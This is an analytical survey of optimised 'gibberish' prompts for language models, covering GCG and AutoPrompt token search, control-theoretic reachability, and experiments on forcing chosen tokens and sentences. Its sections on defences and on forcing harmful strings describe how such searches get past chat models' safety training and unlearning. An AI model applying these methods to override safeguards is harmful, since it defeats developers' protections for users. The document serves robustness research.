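# Whether strange optimised inputs to AI models can be understood and controlled, and what that means for robustness

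## Strange optimised inputs, and what understanding and controlling them would mean

An optimised input is a text or image that an algorithm finds by searching for whatever makes an AI model behave in a chosen way. The search usually doesn't reward readability, and the results often look like garbage. One harmless example is the prompt "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" (the original also has a scrap of Cyrillic in the middle). Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found it by searching for strings that make Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, respond as it does to "Describe the star formation process." Several language models respond to the garbled prompt with facts about how stars form. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, add that the models do so more readily than when asked "What leads to the creation of new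 stars?"

The measurement behind that comparison is narrower than it sounds. Melamed and colleagues estimated how far the model's distribution of responses to each prompt was from its distribution of responses to the original instruction, with zero meaning identical behaviour. The gap was 4.4 for the garbled string and 16.3 for the plain question, which GPT-4 wrote as a guess at what prompt could have produced 100 sample responses. A "what leads to" question invites a differently structured answer from a "describe" instruction, so some of the gap probably comes from phrasing rather than topic. It is still odd that a garbled string reproduces the effect of an English instruction more closely than another English prompt does.

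Some vocabulary helps here. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols; this is why fragments like "Produ" turn up in optimised prompts. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity turns those probabilities into a measure of how unlikely the model finds a whole text:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

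A text would score 1 if the model predicted every token with certainty, and nonsense usually scores very high. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) compared optimised prompts with random tokens and natural text on LLaMA2-7B, another small open model. On a logarithmic scale, the averages were 11.7 for the optimised prompts, 11.6 for the random tokens and 4.1 for the natural text. By this measure, a prompt that reliably produces a chosen sentence is indistinguishable from random tokens.

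Such prompts are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning that they are unlike the data the model trained on. An adversarial input is one that somebody chose to make a model behave in a way its developer or user did not want. An input can have one of these properties without the other. The star prompt is far out of distribution but does no harm, while a persuasive paragraph of ordinary English can be adversarial without looking unusual. "Optimised" describes only how somebody found the input.

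An input transfers if it also works on a model or task other than the one used to find it. Melamed and colleagues took 100 prompts they had optimised on Vicuna-7B, gave them to other models, and had GPT-4 grade whether each response answered the original plain prompt. Google's Gemini Pro earned the top grade on 75 of them, GPT-4 itself on 62 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on 36. These models are now old, but the results show that the prompts don't just exploit a quirk of one set of weights.

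### From altered photographs to gibberish prompts

Research on these inputs began with changes to images that were too small to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a correctly classified image $x$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier give $x + r$ a different label. They called the results adversarial examples. The network AlexNet labelled every altered image in one set an ostrich, although the average distortion was about 0.0065.

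In their experiment with handwritten digits, tiny optimised changes, with a standard deviation of around 0.06 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, brought the accuracy of the targeted networks to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable to a person, but a network still got 51% of them right. So the direction of a change matters far more than its size, and random sampling would almost never find the harmful directions. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with other architectures, or networks trained on entirely separate data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, so it doesn't depend on depth.

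Small perturbations are still an active topic. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses much the same definition, a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, carefully crafted change. Everyone agrees on what the error is with these inputs, because a panda with imperceptible noise added is still a panda.

Inputs that are nonsense throughout have no such original to compare against. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) repeatedly mutated images and kept the variants that a classifier scored most confidently. Within 50 rounds they had images that a digit classifier assigned to a class with 99.99% confidence, though no person would recognise them as digits. No digit is the correct label for these images, so the error is the high confidence. Their leading explanation was that a classifier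 learns the probability of a label given an image, and so must divide up the whole space of possible images, including vast regions with no training examples. On this account, a synthetic image can be far inside the region classified as "starfish" without being close to any photograph of a starfish.

Optimised text is mostly strange in this second way, because readers can see a change to even one word. A search that swaps many words soon produces text that doesn't read like ordinary language. Some cases are mixed, such as when an attacker appends a nonsense suffix to a readable request.

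### How a search finds such a prompt

A gradient measures how much a model's output would change if each number in the input moved slightly. With an image, a search can follow the gradient by adjusting the pixel values directly. Text has nothing halfway between two tokens to move to, but the model represents each token internally as a list of numbers. The gradient with respect to those numbers gives a rough estimate, with little computation, of which token swaps would make the target output more likely. Because the estimate is rough, gradient-guided token search runs the model on a shortlist of promising swaps, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats the process from the new string.

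The idea was in use before it became known as an attack. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2018) used it to fool text classifiers, and *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used it to find out what language models had already learned. In one AutoPrompt test, a model called RoBERTa judged film reviews by filling in a blank after each review. It got 85.2% of test reviews right with the hand-written lead-in "this movie was", and 91.4% with the optimised lead-in "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". The strange lead-in cannot be credited with the whole gain, because the hand-written version had to fill the blank with "fantastic" or "terrible", whereas the automated version also chose which filler words would count as positive or negative.

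*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known version. GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in considering swaps at every position at once, whereas AutoPrompt chooses one position beforehand. Zou and colleagues call this change "seemingly minor", but it let the method get around chatbots' safety training. Most later studies of strange prompts use GCG or a similar method.

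### What would count as understanding

People who disagree about whether these prompts are interpretable are often applying different standards. At least three standards are in use, and a result on one is weak evidence about the others.

The most modest standard is that a person can tell which parts of the input matter. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested this on themselves. The four of them looked at optimised prompts together with the text that a model had produced from each, and marked the tokens that seemed important. These tokens had a median of 2 substitutes that would leave the output unchanged, compared with 15 for the tokens they marked as replaceable, so they could tell to a useful degree. However, they already knew the output, which is a large hint, and a person who can explain an input in hindsight could not necessarily have flagged it in advance. Nguyen and colleagues noticed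 the same thing with images. Their evolved "starfish" contains the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, which is easy to see once somebody has supplied the word.

A more demanding standard requires an analyst to explain what the model does with the input: which tokens it ignores, which ones set the topic, and how its internal processing gets from there to the output. Cherepanova and Zou found that optimised prompts produce internal states that cluster separately from those produced by natural text and by random tokens. This finding does not meet the standard because it does not show what effect the difference has.

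It is also possible to ask for a readable input with the same effect. For the star prompt the answer is trivially yes, since the search began from a plain instruction and tried to imitate it. For a nonsense prompt that somebody found by searching for a bare output, a readable counterpart might not exist. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that it generally will, and that the nonsense comes from a badly posed search. If $q$ is the prompt and $a$ the desired answer, the usual search minimises only the first of these two terms:

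$$-\log P(a \mid q) \; - \; \log P(q)$$

The second term penalises prompts to which the model assigns low probability. Without it, the search may return any string that makes the answer probable, and there are far more unreadable strings than readable ones. Nguyen and colleagues gave a similar diagnosis for images twelve years earlier. They suggested that a system that also estimated how probable an image was could lower its confidence on improbable ones, and a language model does provide such an estimate for text.

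Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested the idea on trivia answers, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model that they had fine-tuned on similar questions. Plain GCG found prompts that made the answers more probable than the real questions did, but almost none were fluent. Their own method makes random edits and accepts or rejects them based on both the answer's probability and the prompt's fluency. It produced prompts nearly as natural as the real questions, though the answers became modestly less probable. Adding a fluency term does not seem to be enough on its own, since Melamed and colleagues added one to GCG in 2023 and got more readable prompts that imitated the originals less well. The newer method also starts from a fluent draft, written by a model that works backwards from answer to question, which probably explains much of its success.

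A readable prompt isn't a translation of a nonsense prompt just because both yield the same answer. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closer to translation in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for garbled strings that models could turn back into a given plain passage, then asked questions about the content. GPT-4o, which was not used in the search, answered 88% of the questions correctly from the garbled passages and 98% from the plain ones. This shows that some gibberish can be decoded, but because the search selected for strings that models could decode, it is much weaker evidence about whether an arbitrary GCG prompt has a plain meaning.

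### What would count as control

Control splits in a similar way, into reachability and predictable editing. An output is reachable if some input within a stated length limit makes the model produce it. Finding such an input proves that the output is reachable, but a failed search proves very little because it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. Predictable editing is the ability to predict how a given change to an input will change the output. Someone who can find an input for a chosen output but can't predict the effects of editing it doesn't understand how the input works.

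One of the prompts in Cherepanova and Zou shows how much the results of the tests can differ. It makes Vicuna-7B produce, word for word, the sentence "Porrorchis is a genus of worms belonging to the family Plagiorhynchidae", so that output is reachable. The prompt is mostly gibberish, but it contains "family", "genus" and "Pororno", so a reader who knows the output can guess which parts matter. Across all the working prompts in the study, removing or replacing a single token made more than 70% of them fail, so changing a piece of the gibberish might not be harmless.

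Some edits to optimised prompts have predictable effects. Rakotonirina and colleagues had an optimised prompt containing the word "Phoenix" that led a model to write about "the largest city in Arizona". When they replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto", the model wrote "the largest city in Canada", as a naive reader would expect. Yet reordering the tokens of their prompts almost always destroyed the effect, with an average overlap with the original output of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Any claim that these prompts are predictable therefore has to specify the kind of edit. Being able to predict that an edit will probably break a prompt also does not let anyone steer the output.

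### What a defender could do with the answers

Safety training may not cover prompts this far from ordinary language. Cherepanova and Zou found that models were no harder to force into producing harmful sentences than innocent ones. On Vicuna-7B, their searches succeeded for 81% of the harmful sentences and 66% of the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles. The difference may be partly because the harmful sentences were easier for the models to predict. Even so, if safety training had covered such prompts, the harmful sentences should have been clearly harder to force.

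If strange inputs share some regularity that a defender can describe, the defender can look for it or train against it. The obvious regularity to look for is high perplexity. Nguyen and colleagues made an early attempt at training, with mixed results. They added their fooling images to the training data under a new label, then evolved new ones against the retrained network. This did not help with digits, even after 15 rounds. For a classifier of natural photographs, median confidence in the new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained photograph classifier also put the new label on 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same type of image generator, so it had learned the look of that generator and was protected only against images made that way.

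Attackers can also use any regularity that is published. An account of which tokens carry the effect shows a defender what to watch and an attacker where to concentrate the search. Readable equivalents would let a human reviewer see what a suspicious prompt is for, but an attacker who could produce them on demand would get past any filter that depends on attacks looking improbable.

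## Theory and search experiments: which outputs an optimised prompt can force

An attacker's gain from optimised prompts depends first on which outputs a prompt can force. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, is the study of which outputs a machine can be made to produce. It describes the machine by a state that changes over time, partly by itself and partly in response to an input that somebody chooses. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) described language models in these terms and then measured how often short prompts could force a chosen token.

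### The model as a system to steer

In this description the state is simply the text so far. Each step adds one token, which comes from the user if the user supplies one and from the model otherwise:

$$\mathbf{x}(t+1)=\begin{cases}\mathbf{x}(t)+u(t) & \text{if the user supplies a token}\\ \mathbf{x}(t)+x',\quad x'\sim P_{LM}(x'\mid\mathbf{x}(t)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the text at step $t$, the plus sign means appending a token, $u(t)$ is the user's token, and $P_{LM}$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token. Bhargava and colleagues remove the randomness by always selecting the most likely next token (greedy decoding), so each input leads to exactly one output.

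The user does not control the whole text. Part of it, $\mathbf{x}_0$, is fixed, and in the experiments the user may only put a prompt $\mathbf{u}$ of at most $k$ tokens in front of it. The reachable set contains every output $\mathbf{y}$ that some such prompt can bring about:

$$R_y^k(\mathbf{x}_0)=\{\mathbf{y} : \text{for some } \mathbf{u} \text{ with } |\mathbf{u}|\le k,\ \text{the model continues } \mathbf{u}+\mathbf{x}_0 \text{ with } \mathbf{y}\}$$

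The definition excludes the trivial case in which the user types the desired output and the model adds nothing, but it allows a prompt that asks a chatbot to repeat a sentence. Without a limit on prompt length, almost any sentence would therefore count as reachable in a model that follows instructions. The interesting question is which outputs a prompt can force when it is too short to spell them out.

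A model would be fully controllable if every sequence of tokens were reachable from every fixed text, which nobody could check. Bhargava and colleagues therefore use a statistical version. They take a set of examples, each pairing a fixed text with a target output, and call the model $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on that set if the share of targets outside the reachable set is at most $\epsilon$:

$$\Pr\{\mathbf{y}\notin R_y^k(\mathbf{x}_0)\}\le\epsilon$$

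Because a failed search doesn't prove that a target is out of reach, experiments can only put a lower bound on the reachable set.

### What one attention layer rules out

Showing that no prompt can produce a given output requires a proof, and Bhargava and colleagues have one for self-attention, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. An attention layer represents each token as a vector and replaces that vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. A prompt can shift these averages for the fixed text that follows it, but only by a limited amount.

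Take token $i$ of a fixed text with $m$ tokens. The layer gives every token a weight according to how well it matches token $i$. The total weight on the fixed text's own tokens is

$$g_i=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{x}_i\mathbf{W}_q\mathbf{W}_{\text{key}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{x}_j$ are the vectors for tokens $i$ and $j$, $\mathbf{W}_q$ and $\mathbf{W}_{\text{key}}$ are learned matrices (called query and key) that determine what counts as a match, and $d_{\text{key}}$ is the number of entries in each key vector. If $s_i$ is the total weight on the prompt's tokens, the layer's output for token $i$ is

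$$\mathbf{Y}^i=\frac{g_i}{g_i+s_i}\,\mathbf{Y}_x^{\max,i}+\frac{s_i}{g_i+s_i}\,\bar{\mathbf{v}}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{Y}_x^{\max,i}$ is the layer's output with no prompt, and $\bar{\mathbf{v}}_i$ is the weighted average of what the prompt's tokens contribute.

Suppose somebody wants the output $\mathbf{Y}^*$. The no-prompt output usually has a part that points in some other direction, written $\mathbf{Y}_{x,\perp}^{\max,i}$, and the prompt has to cancel it. If that part is too large, no prompt can. The theorem states that $\mathbf{Y}^*$ is unreachable if, for any token $i$,

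$$\|\mathbf{Y}_{x,\perp}^{\max,i}\|>k\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_v M_u,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sigma_q\,\sigma_{\text{key}}\,M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}$$

The double bars denote a vector's size. $M_u$ and $M_x$ are the sizes of the largest token vectors in the prompt and in the fixed text, respectively. The symbols $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_{\text{key}}$ and $\sigma_v$ are the most that the query, key and value matrices can stretch a vector (their largest singular values). The greatest weight that one prompt token could receive is therefore $e^{\alpha}$. The value matrix computes each token's contribution, so the largest contribution a prompt token could make is $\sigma_v M_u$.

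The threshold on the right rises in proportion to $k$, so a longer prompt leaves less out of reach. It falls as $g_i$ grows, so fixed text that attends strongly to itself is harder to override. (A remark in the paper's appendix draws the opposite conclusion about $g_i$, which does not fit the inequality.)

In practice the theorem rules out little, because it allows for a prompt in which every token attracts the greatest possible weight, which real tokens will rarely do. If the largest prompt vector is as big as the largest vector in the fixed text, the condition can't hold once the prompt has at least as many tokens as the fixed text. This follows from the definitions, since $g_i$ is then at most $m e^{\alpha}$ and the no-prompt output is at most $\sigma_v M_x$ in size.

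The proof also covers only one attention layer, but a model stacks many of them with other operations in between, and Bhargava and colleagues describe the multi-layer case as an open problem. Many different vectors make the same token the most likely, so forcing a word doesn't require one exact vector. Nobody could use the theorem to list words or sentences that are safe from optimised prompts.

### Leaving gibberish out

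A few months earlier, in *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) had reached a much more sweeping conclusion about a narrower set of outputs. They consider only meaningful sentences, defined as anything somebody could assemble from pieces of text found on the internet, and they define a meaning as a class of sentences they count as equivalent. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model produce that sentence almost certainly and in a limited number of steps. They argue that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in the space of meanings, and that a skilled adversary could therefore steer it to any meaning.

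Besides treating nonsense differently, Bhargava and colleagues ask about exact tokens and very short prompts, while Soatto and colleagues ask about meanings and allow a conversation of many turns. The "almost certainly" is needed because a model that samples its tokens at random has some chance, however small, of producing nearly any string. Without that condition, nearly every string would count as reachable.

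The argument for controllability assumes that a well-trained model can produce every meaningful output from some meaningful input. Soatto and colleagues call this assumption "the most fragile element of our analysis" and say that testing it would require infeasibly large experiments. Their experiments instead test whether language models can judge complete sentences as human raters do. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) likewise describes their result as a proof under idealised assumptions, with probabilities that may be negligible in practice.

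A more basic problem is that the theory of Soatto and colleagues doesn't apply to optimised nonsense prompts such as the star-formation prompt. They write that a well-trained bot fed gibberish is operating out of distribution, so its reachable set can't be predicted. They still recommend safeguards on a model's inputs as well as its outputs, partly because arbitrary inputs might extract information that meaningful ones cannot. Most of what we know about reachability for nonsense prompts comes from running searches.

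### Forcing a single token

Bhargava and colleagues took fragments of Wikipedia text, 8 to 32 tokens long in the main test, and searched for a prompt that would make a chosen token follow each fragment. They began with one-token prompts and lengthened them up to ten tokens, stopping at the first success. For one-token prompts they could try the entire vocabulary, so a failure at that length shows that no one-token prompt works. From four tokens upwards they used GCG with only 34 rounds of swaps. The percentages are the shares of targets they reached with prompts of ten tokens or fewer.

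| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The token that really came next in Wikipedia | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| The model's 75 likeliest next tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Tokens from anywhere in the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The top row is the least surprising, because even without a prompt the true next token would often have been the model's first choice or close to it. The second row pools all the targets for each model, so some tokens may have been reachable less than 85% of the time. It also comes from only 25 fragments of text, or 10 for the largest model.

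The bottom row, which is the one relevant to attacks, covers 616 targets ranging from the model's most likely next token to its least likely. If the 46% success rate is representative, prompts of ten tokens or fewer can force about 30,000 of Falcon's 65,536 tokens after a typical fragment, and a longer search would probably have found more. Some of the tokens ranked least likely became the model's first choice after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets the search reached, original rank had almost no relation to the prompt length needed.

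A developer therefore can't assume that an output is out of an attacker's reach just because the model gives it a tiny probability after ordinary text. Targets that were already very likely never needed long prompts, but otherwise a target's probability was a poor guide to how hard it was to force.

Bhargava and colleagues also noticed that each extra prompt token removed a roughly constant fraction of the remaining failures. They leave open whether this pattern holds for prompt lengths outside the range they tested.

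### Why a passage is harder than a token

The single-token test is easy to pass. Falcon's vocabulary allows about $10^{48}$ different ten-token prompts but only 65,536 one-token targets, which is roughly $10^{43}$ prompts for every target. We should therefore expect a good search to find working prompts for many of the targets.

The surplus disappears as the target gets longer. With greedy decoding each prompt produces one output, so prompts of $k$ tokens can reach at most $V^k$ different passages, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. There are $V^n$ possible passages of $n$ tokens, which gives

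$$\text{share of passages reachable}\;\le\;\frac{V^k}{V^n}=V^{\,k-n}$$

If the passage is just one token longer than the prompt, more than 99.99% of all possible passages are out of reach, whatever the model and however good the search. Including shorter prompts barely changes this figure. But nearly all possible passages are gibberish, and sensible ones are such a small fraction that, by counting alone, prompts could still force all of them.

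Forcing a sensible sentence is difficult because one prompt must make the first target token the most likely, then the second given the first, and so on to the end. Natural language makes this easier, because after "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in" a model needs little help from the prompt to continue with "Minneapolis". Random strings are harder to force because their earlier tokens don't help predict the later ones.

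*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) makes a related argument, based on its experiments, that even a very long prompt can't always make a model produce a particular target passage.

The counting argument depends on prompts being made of tokens. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) considers an attacker who can feed a model arbitrary vectors in place of the fixed vectors that stand for tokens. It proves that, in principle, for any sentence, some such input makes the model produce it. The paper notes that its theorems do not directly apply to ordinary prompts. An attacker could supply arbitrary vectors to an open model running on their own computer, but not by typing into a chatbot.

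### Forcing whole sentences

Cherepanova and Zou ran the harder test, using 800 target sentences. They took 200 each from the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, the first sentences of corporate emails, and harmful strings, such as threats and abuse, in the AdvBench collection. For each target, they used GCG to search for a 20-token prompt, starting from a row of exclamation marks and running 1,000 rounds. They tested four chat models, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. A prompt counted as successful only if the model's reply contained the target word for word.

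| Model | Wikipedia | News | Emails | Harmful strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

The searches succeeded much less often on longer targets. For targets of up to 10 tokens, they succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates were below 20% and below 10% respectively. This fall is steeper than a constant risk of failure per token would produce, since a 91% success rate at 10 tokens would then still leave about 80% at 22. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that a gibberish prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of the reply, after which the model relies more on what it has just written. It may also be that a 20-token prompt can't carry enough information about a long sentence,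 or that the search gets stuck more often when it has more tokens to match.

Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised success on Llama-2-7B from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines. The search method also mattered, since AutoPrompt reached only 15% on the same Wikipedia targets. The percentages in the table therefore depend on the search method and budget as well as the model, and another attacker could do better or worse.

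The predictability of the target also mattered, although the evidence is coarser. The sources with the highest success rates, Wikipedia and the harmful strings, also had the sentences that were most predictable to the models on average. Cherepanova and Zou found no clear trend among individual sentences, so the pattern appears only across four sources, which differ in many other ways. Their test with random token strings is more convincing. The searches forced fewer than 3% of these, even though the same method often worked on real sentences.

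These experiments suggest there are limits to what an optimised prompt can make a model produce. In 2024 tests on small models, a 20-token prompt could often force a short, natural sentence, sometimes a longer one, and almost never a random string. Small edits broke most of the prompts that worked.

### Were the harmful sentences really easier?

The last column of Cherepanova and Zou's table shows that harmful strings were easier to force than every other kind of text on all four models. Cherepanova and Zou infer that chat models may lack alignment on out-of-distribution prompts, meaning that safety training has no effect on them. But the harmful strings also differ from the other targets in content, predictability and probably length, and Cherepanova and Zou do not report target lengths by source. Success fell steeply with length, so even a modest difference in length could produce a gap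 of 15 points.

The scoring rule explains part of the gap between harmful strings and Wikipedia sentences. In an appendix, Cherepanova and Zou also counted replies that a separate sentence-comparison model judged very close in meaning to the target. On Vicuna-7B, this shrank the gap from 15 points to 3 (83% for harmful strings against 80% for Wikipedia). On Vicuna-13B the gap reversed, with 80% for harmful strings and 84% for Wikipedia. With 200 sentences in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance. On the two Llama models, the harmful strings stayed ahead by 9 and 11 points.

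One failed prompt suggests why the rule matters. The target was "Moskva is the second and final studio album by Russian pop group Glukoza", and Vicuna-7B produced a sentence that opened the same way but was about a Russian post-hardcore band called Glintshake. Wikipedia sentences contain many names that a model can get wrong in this way, and threats and insults probably contain fewer.

Other measurements in the same study support the inference better than the success rates do. Cherepanova and Zou measured how unlikely each target was after an optimised prompt and after the plain request "Repeat this sentence" followed by the target. Lower numbers mean the model gives the target a higher probability.

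| Model | Plain request: Wikipedia | Plain request: harmful | Optimised: Wikipedia | Optimised: harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.90 | 2.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.57 | 2.19 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

After the plain request, all four models assigned lower probability to the harmful sentences than to the Wikipedia ones, as one would expect if safety training makes them less likely to repeat abuse. After the optimised prompts, all four assigned higher probability to the harmful sentences. Both comparisons use the same kinds of target, so the choice of sentences alone is less likely to explain the reversal.

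This is still not decisive. Copying a sentence from the prompt is easy however predictable the sentence is, but predictability probably helps a great deal when the prompt is gibberish. The harmful strings may therefore have had an advantage in the second test that hid some remaining resistance. The evidence fits the modest claim that any resistance left over from safety training was too weak to outweigh the other differences between the targets, but it does not show that there was none.

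A matched comparison would pair each harmful sentence with a harmless one of the same length and style, with a similar number of names. The two should also be equally probable under the base model, the version from before safety training. Safety training can itself make harmful text less probable, so matching on the chat model's probabilities would remove part of the effect under study.

The experiment would then run the same searches on the base model and the chat model. If safety training has no effect against gibberish prompts, the difference in how easily harmful and harmless targets can be forced should be the same in both. Cherepanova and Zou tested no base models, so harmful strings may have been even easier to force before safety training, which would mean the training helped somewhat.

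### Forcing what a model has been trained to forget

The unlearning experiment comes closer to a before-and-after design. Other researchers had fine-tuned a version of Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books. Cherepanova and Zou compiled 60 target texts about the books and ran the same searches on both models. The success rate was 66% on the original model and 36% on the fine-tuned one. The average log perplexity of the targets rose from 3.19 to 4.28, which means a typical token was about a third as likely after fine-tuning.

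The drop is too large to be an accident of sampling, even with 60 targets. It is evidence that fine-tuning can make a chosen kind of content harder to force with gibberish, and it should be weighed against the result on harmful strings. Cherepanova and Zou do not report whether unrelated sentences from Wikipedia also became harder to force, as they would have if fine-tuning had made the model harder to steer in general.

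The remaining 36% is weaker evidence that the model still remembered the books. A search for a prompt that makes the model produce a given sentence can succeed even if the model never knew that sentence. Some of the target sentences were wrong about the books. One gives Hermione a white cat named Snowy, though her cat is ginger and called Crookshanks. Another names Draco's parents as "Lucinda and Cygnus Malfoy", though they are Lucius and Narcissa. Cherepanova and Zou explain that some targets were answers to trivia questions, which is presumably how the mistakes got in. Forcing a model to repeat a false statement shows that a prompt can produce it, but is not evidence that the model remembers the books.

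A better test of forgetting would compare how easily optimised prompts can force the fine-tuned model to output true sentences about the books and invented sentences of the same form. If the true ones were still easier to force, some of the knowledge would probably have survived.

### Newer work on reachability

Researchers have increasingly used control theory to study language models since 2023. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and describes three ways to steer a model: optimising its inputs, editing its parameters and intervening on its internal activations. The most thorough recent measurements, however, concern ordinary requests rather than optimised inputs.

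Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate a reachable set by sampling. They draw many requests at random from a list that the experimenter defines, record a measurable property of each reply, such as how formal it is, and sort the results into $N$ bands. To be confident, with probability $1-\delta$, of having seen every band that comes up at least a fraction $p$ of the time, one needs a number of samples $m$ satisfying

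$$m\;\ge\;\max\!\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

With ten bands, 95% confidence and $p=0.05$, this comes to 104 samples. The method needs no access to the model's internals and makes no assumptions about how the model works.

They then asked three small models for stories at a requested level of formality from 0 to 1, and told each model after every attempt whether it had been too formal or too informal. None of the three could cover the full range within five turns without worked examples, but Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could when given five. SmolLM3-3B still could not. The models often overshot when corrected. Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones covered more of the range, but even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers.

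These results are consistent with the finding that a few odd tokens can force nearly half of a model's vocabulary. The sampling method deliberately ignores outcomes that are rare among the requests it draws, and optimised prompts are extremely rare. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input did produce stories at the extremes of the scale. A model can therefore be able to produce an output but fail to produce it for a user who asks in the normal way. A low score on a test like this doesn't show that the model is safe from attackers.

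A non-exhaustive literature search found no experiment that repeats the optimised-prompt tests on much larger models or on reasoning models. The figures in this section for forcing tokens and sentences come from models of 7 to 40 billion parameters released in 2023. They don't settle whether larger models are harder to force. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was harder to force than the 7-billion one, but Vicuna showed no consistent difference between sizes, and Falcon-40b was about as easy to steer as Falcon-7b.

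None of these tests covered reasoning models, which write a long passage of intermediate text before they answer. A prompt meant to force the answer has to keep its influence through all of that text. Bhargava and colleagues' definitions allow for this by reading the output at a later step, but they tested only the token immediately after the fixed text and listed reasoning among the open problems. If Cherepanova and Zou are right that a gibberish prompt mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, a reasoning model's final answer should be harder to force word for word. But an attacker might only need to influence the first steps of the reasoning and let the model continue from there.

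## Comparison experiments: whether nonsense prompts carry the content of plain ones

A nonsense prompt that forces a particular output might carry the content of a plain request in a form that people can't read, or it might produce the output in a way that has nothing to do with meaning. Two groups have looked for such content by comparing nonsense prompts with plain ones. Melamed and colleagues checked whether both kinds of prompt lead to the same replies. Duan and colleagues put the content of a plain passage into garbled text and asked models questions about the passage.

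### Measuring how alike two prompts are

Two prompts are functionally equivalent if the model gives the same distribution of continuations after each. Melamed and colleagues measure how far a prompt $p$ falls short of matching a plain prompt $p^*$ with a standard quantity called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$d_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d\mid p^*)-\log P(d\mid p)\big]$$

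Here $d$ is a reply and $P(d\mid p)$ is the probability that the model gives that reply after prompt $p$. The formula gives the average drop in log probability, over the model's replies to the plain prompt, when the other prompt is used instead.

Suppose the model has only two possible replies to the plain prompt and gives them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. After a garbled prompt, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is then

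$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.6}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.4}\approx 0.23-0.14=0.09$$

Another garbled prompt gives the two replies with probabilities 0.98 and 0.02. It favours the same reply as the plain prompt, but its divergence is 0.30 because it almost never produces the less common reply.

The measure penalises extra replies less than missing ones. If a garbled prompt matched the plain one's distribution of replies half the time and produced unrelated text the other half, its divergence would be only $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A low score therefore doesn't rule out occasional strange behaviour.

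Nobody can list every possible reply, so Melamed and colleagues sample 100 replies to the plain prompt and average over those. The term $\log P(d\mid p^*)$ doesn't depend on $p$, so the search can ignore it and look for the prompt that makes the sampled replies most probable:

$$\hat{p}=\arg\max_{p}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\log P(d_i\mid p)$$

GCG searches using only the replies, not the plain prompt, so any of the plain prompt's wording that appears in the result must have been recovered from the replies.

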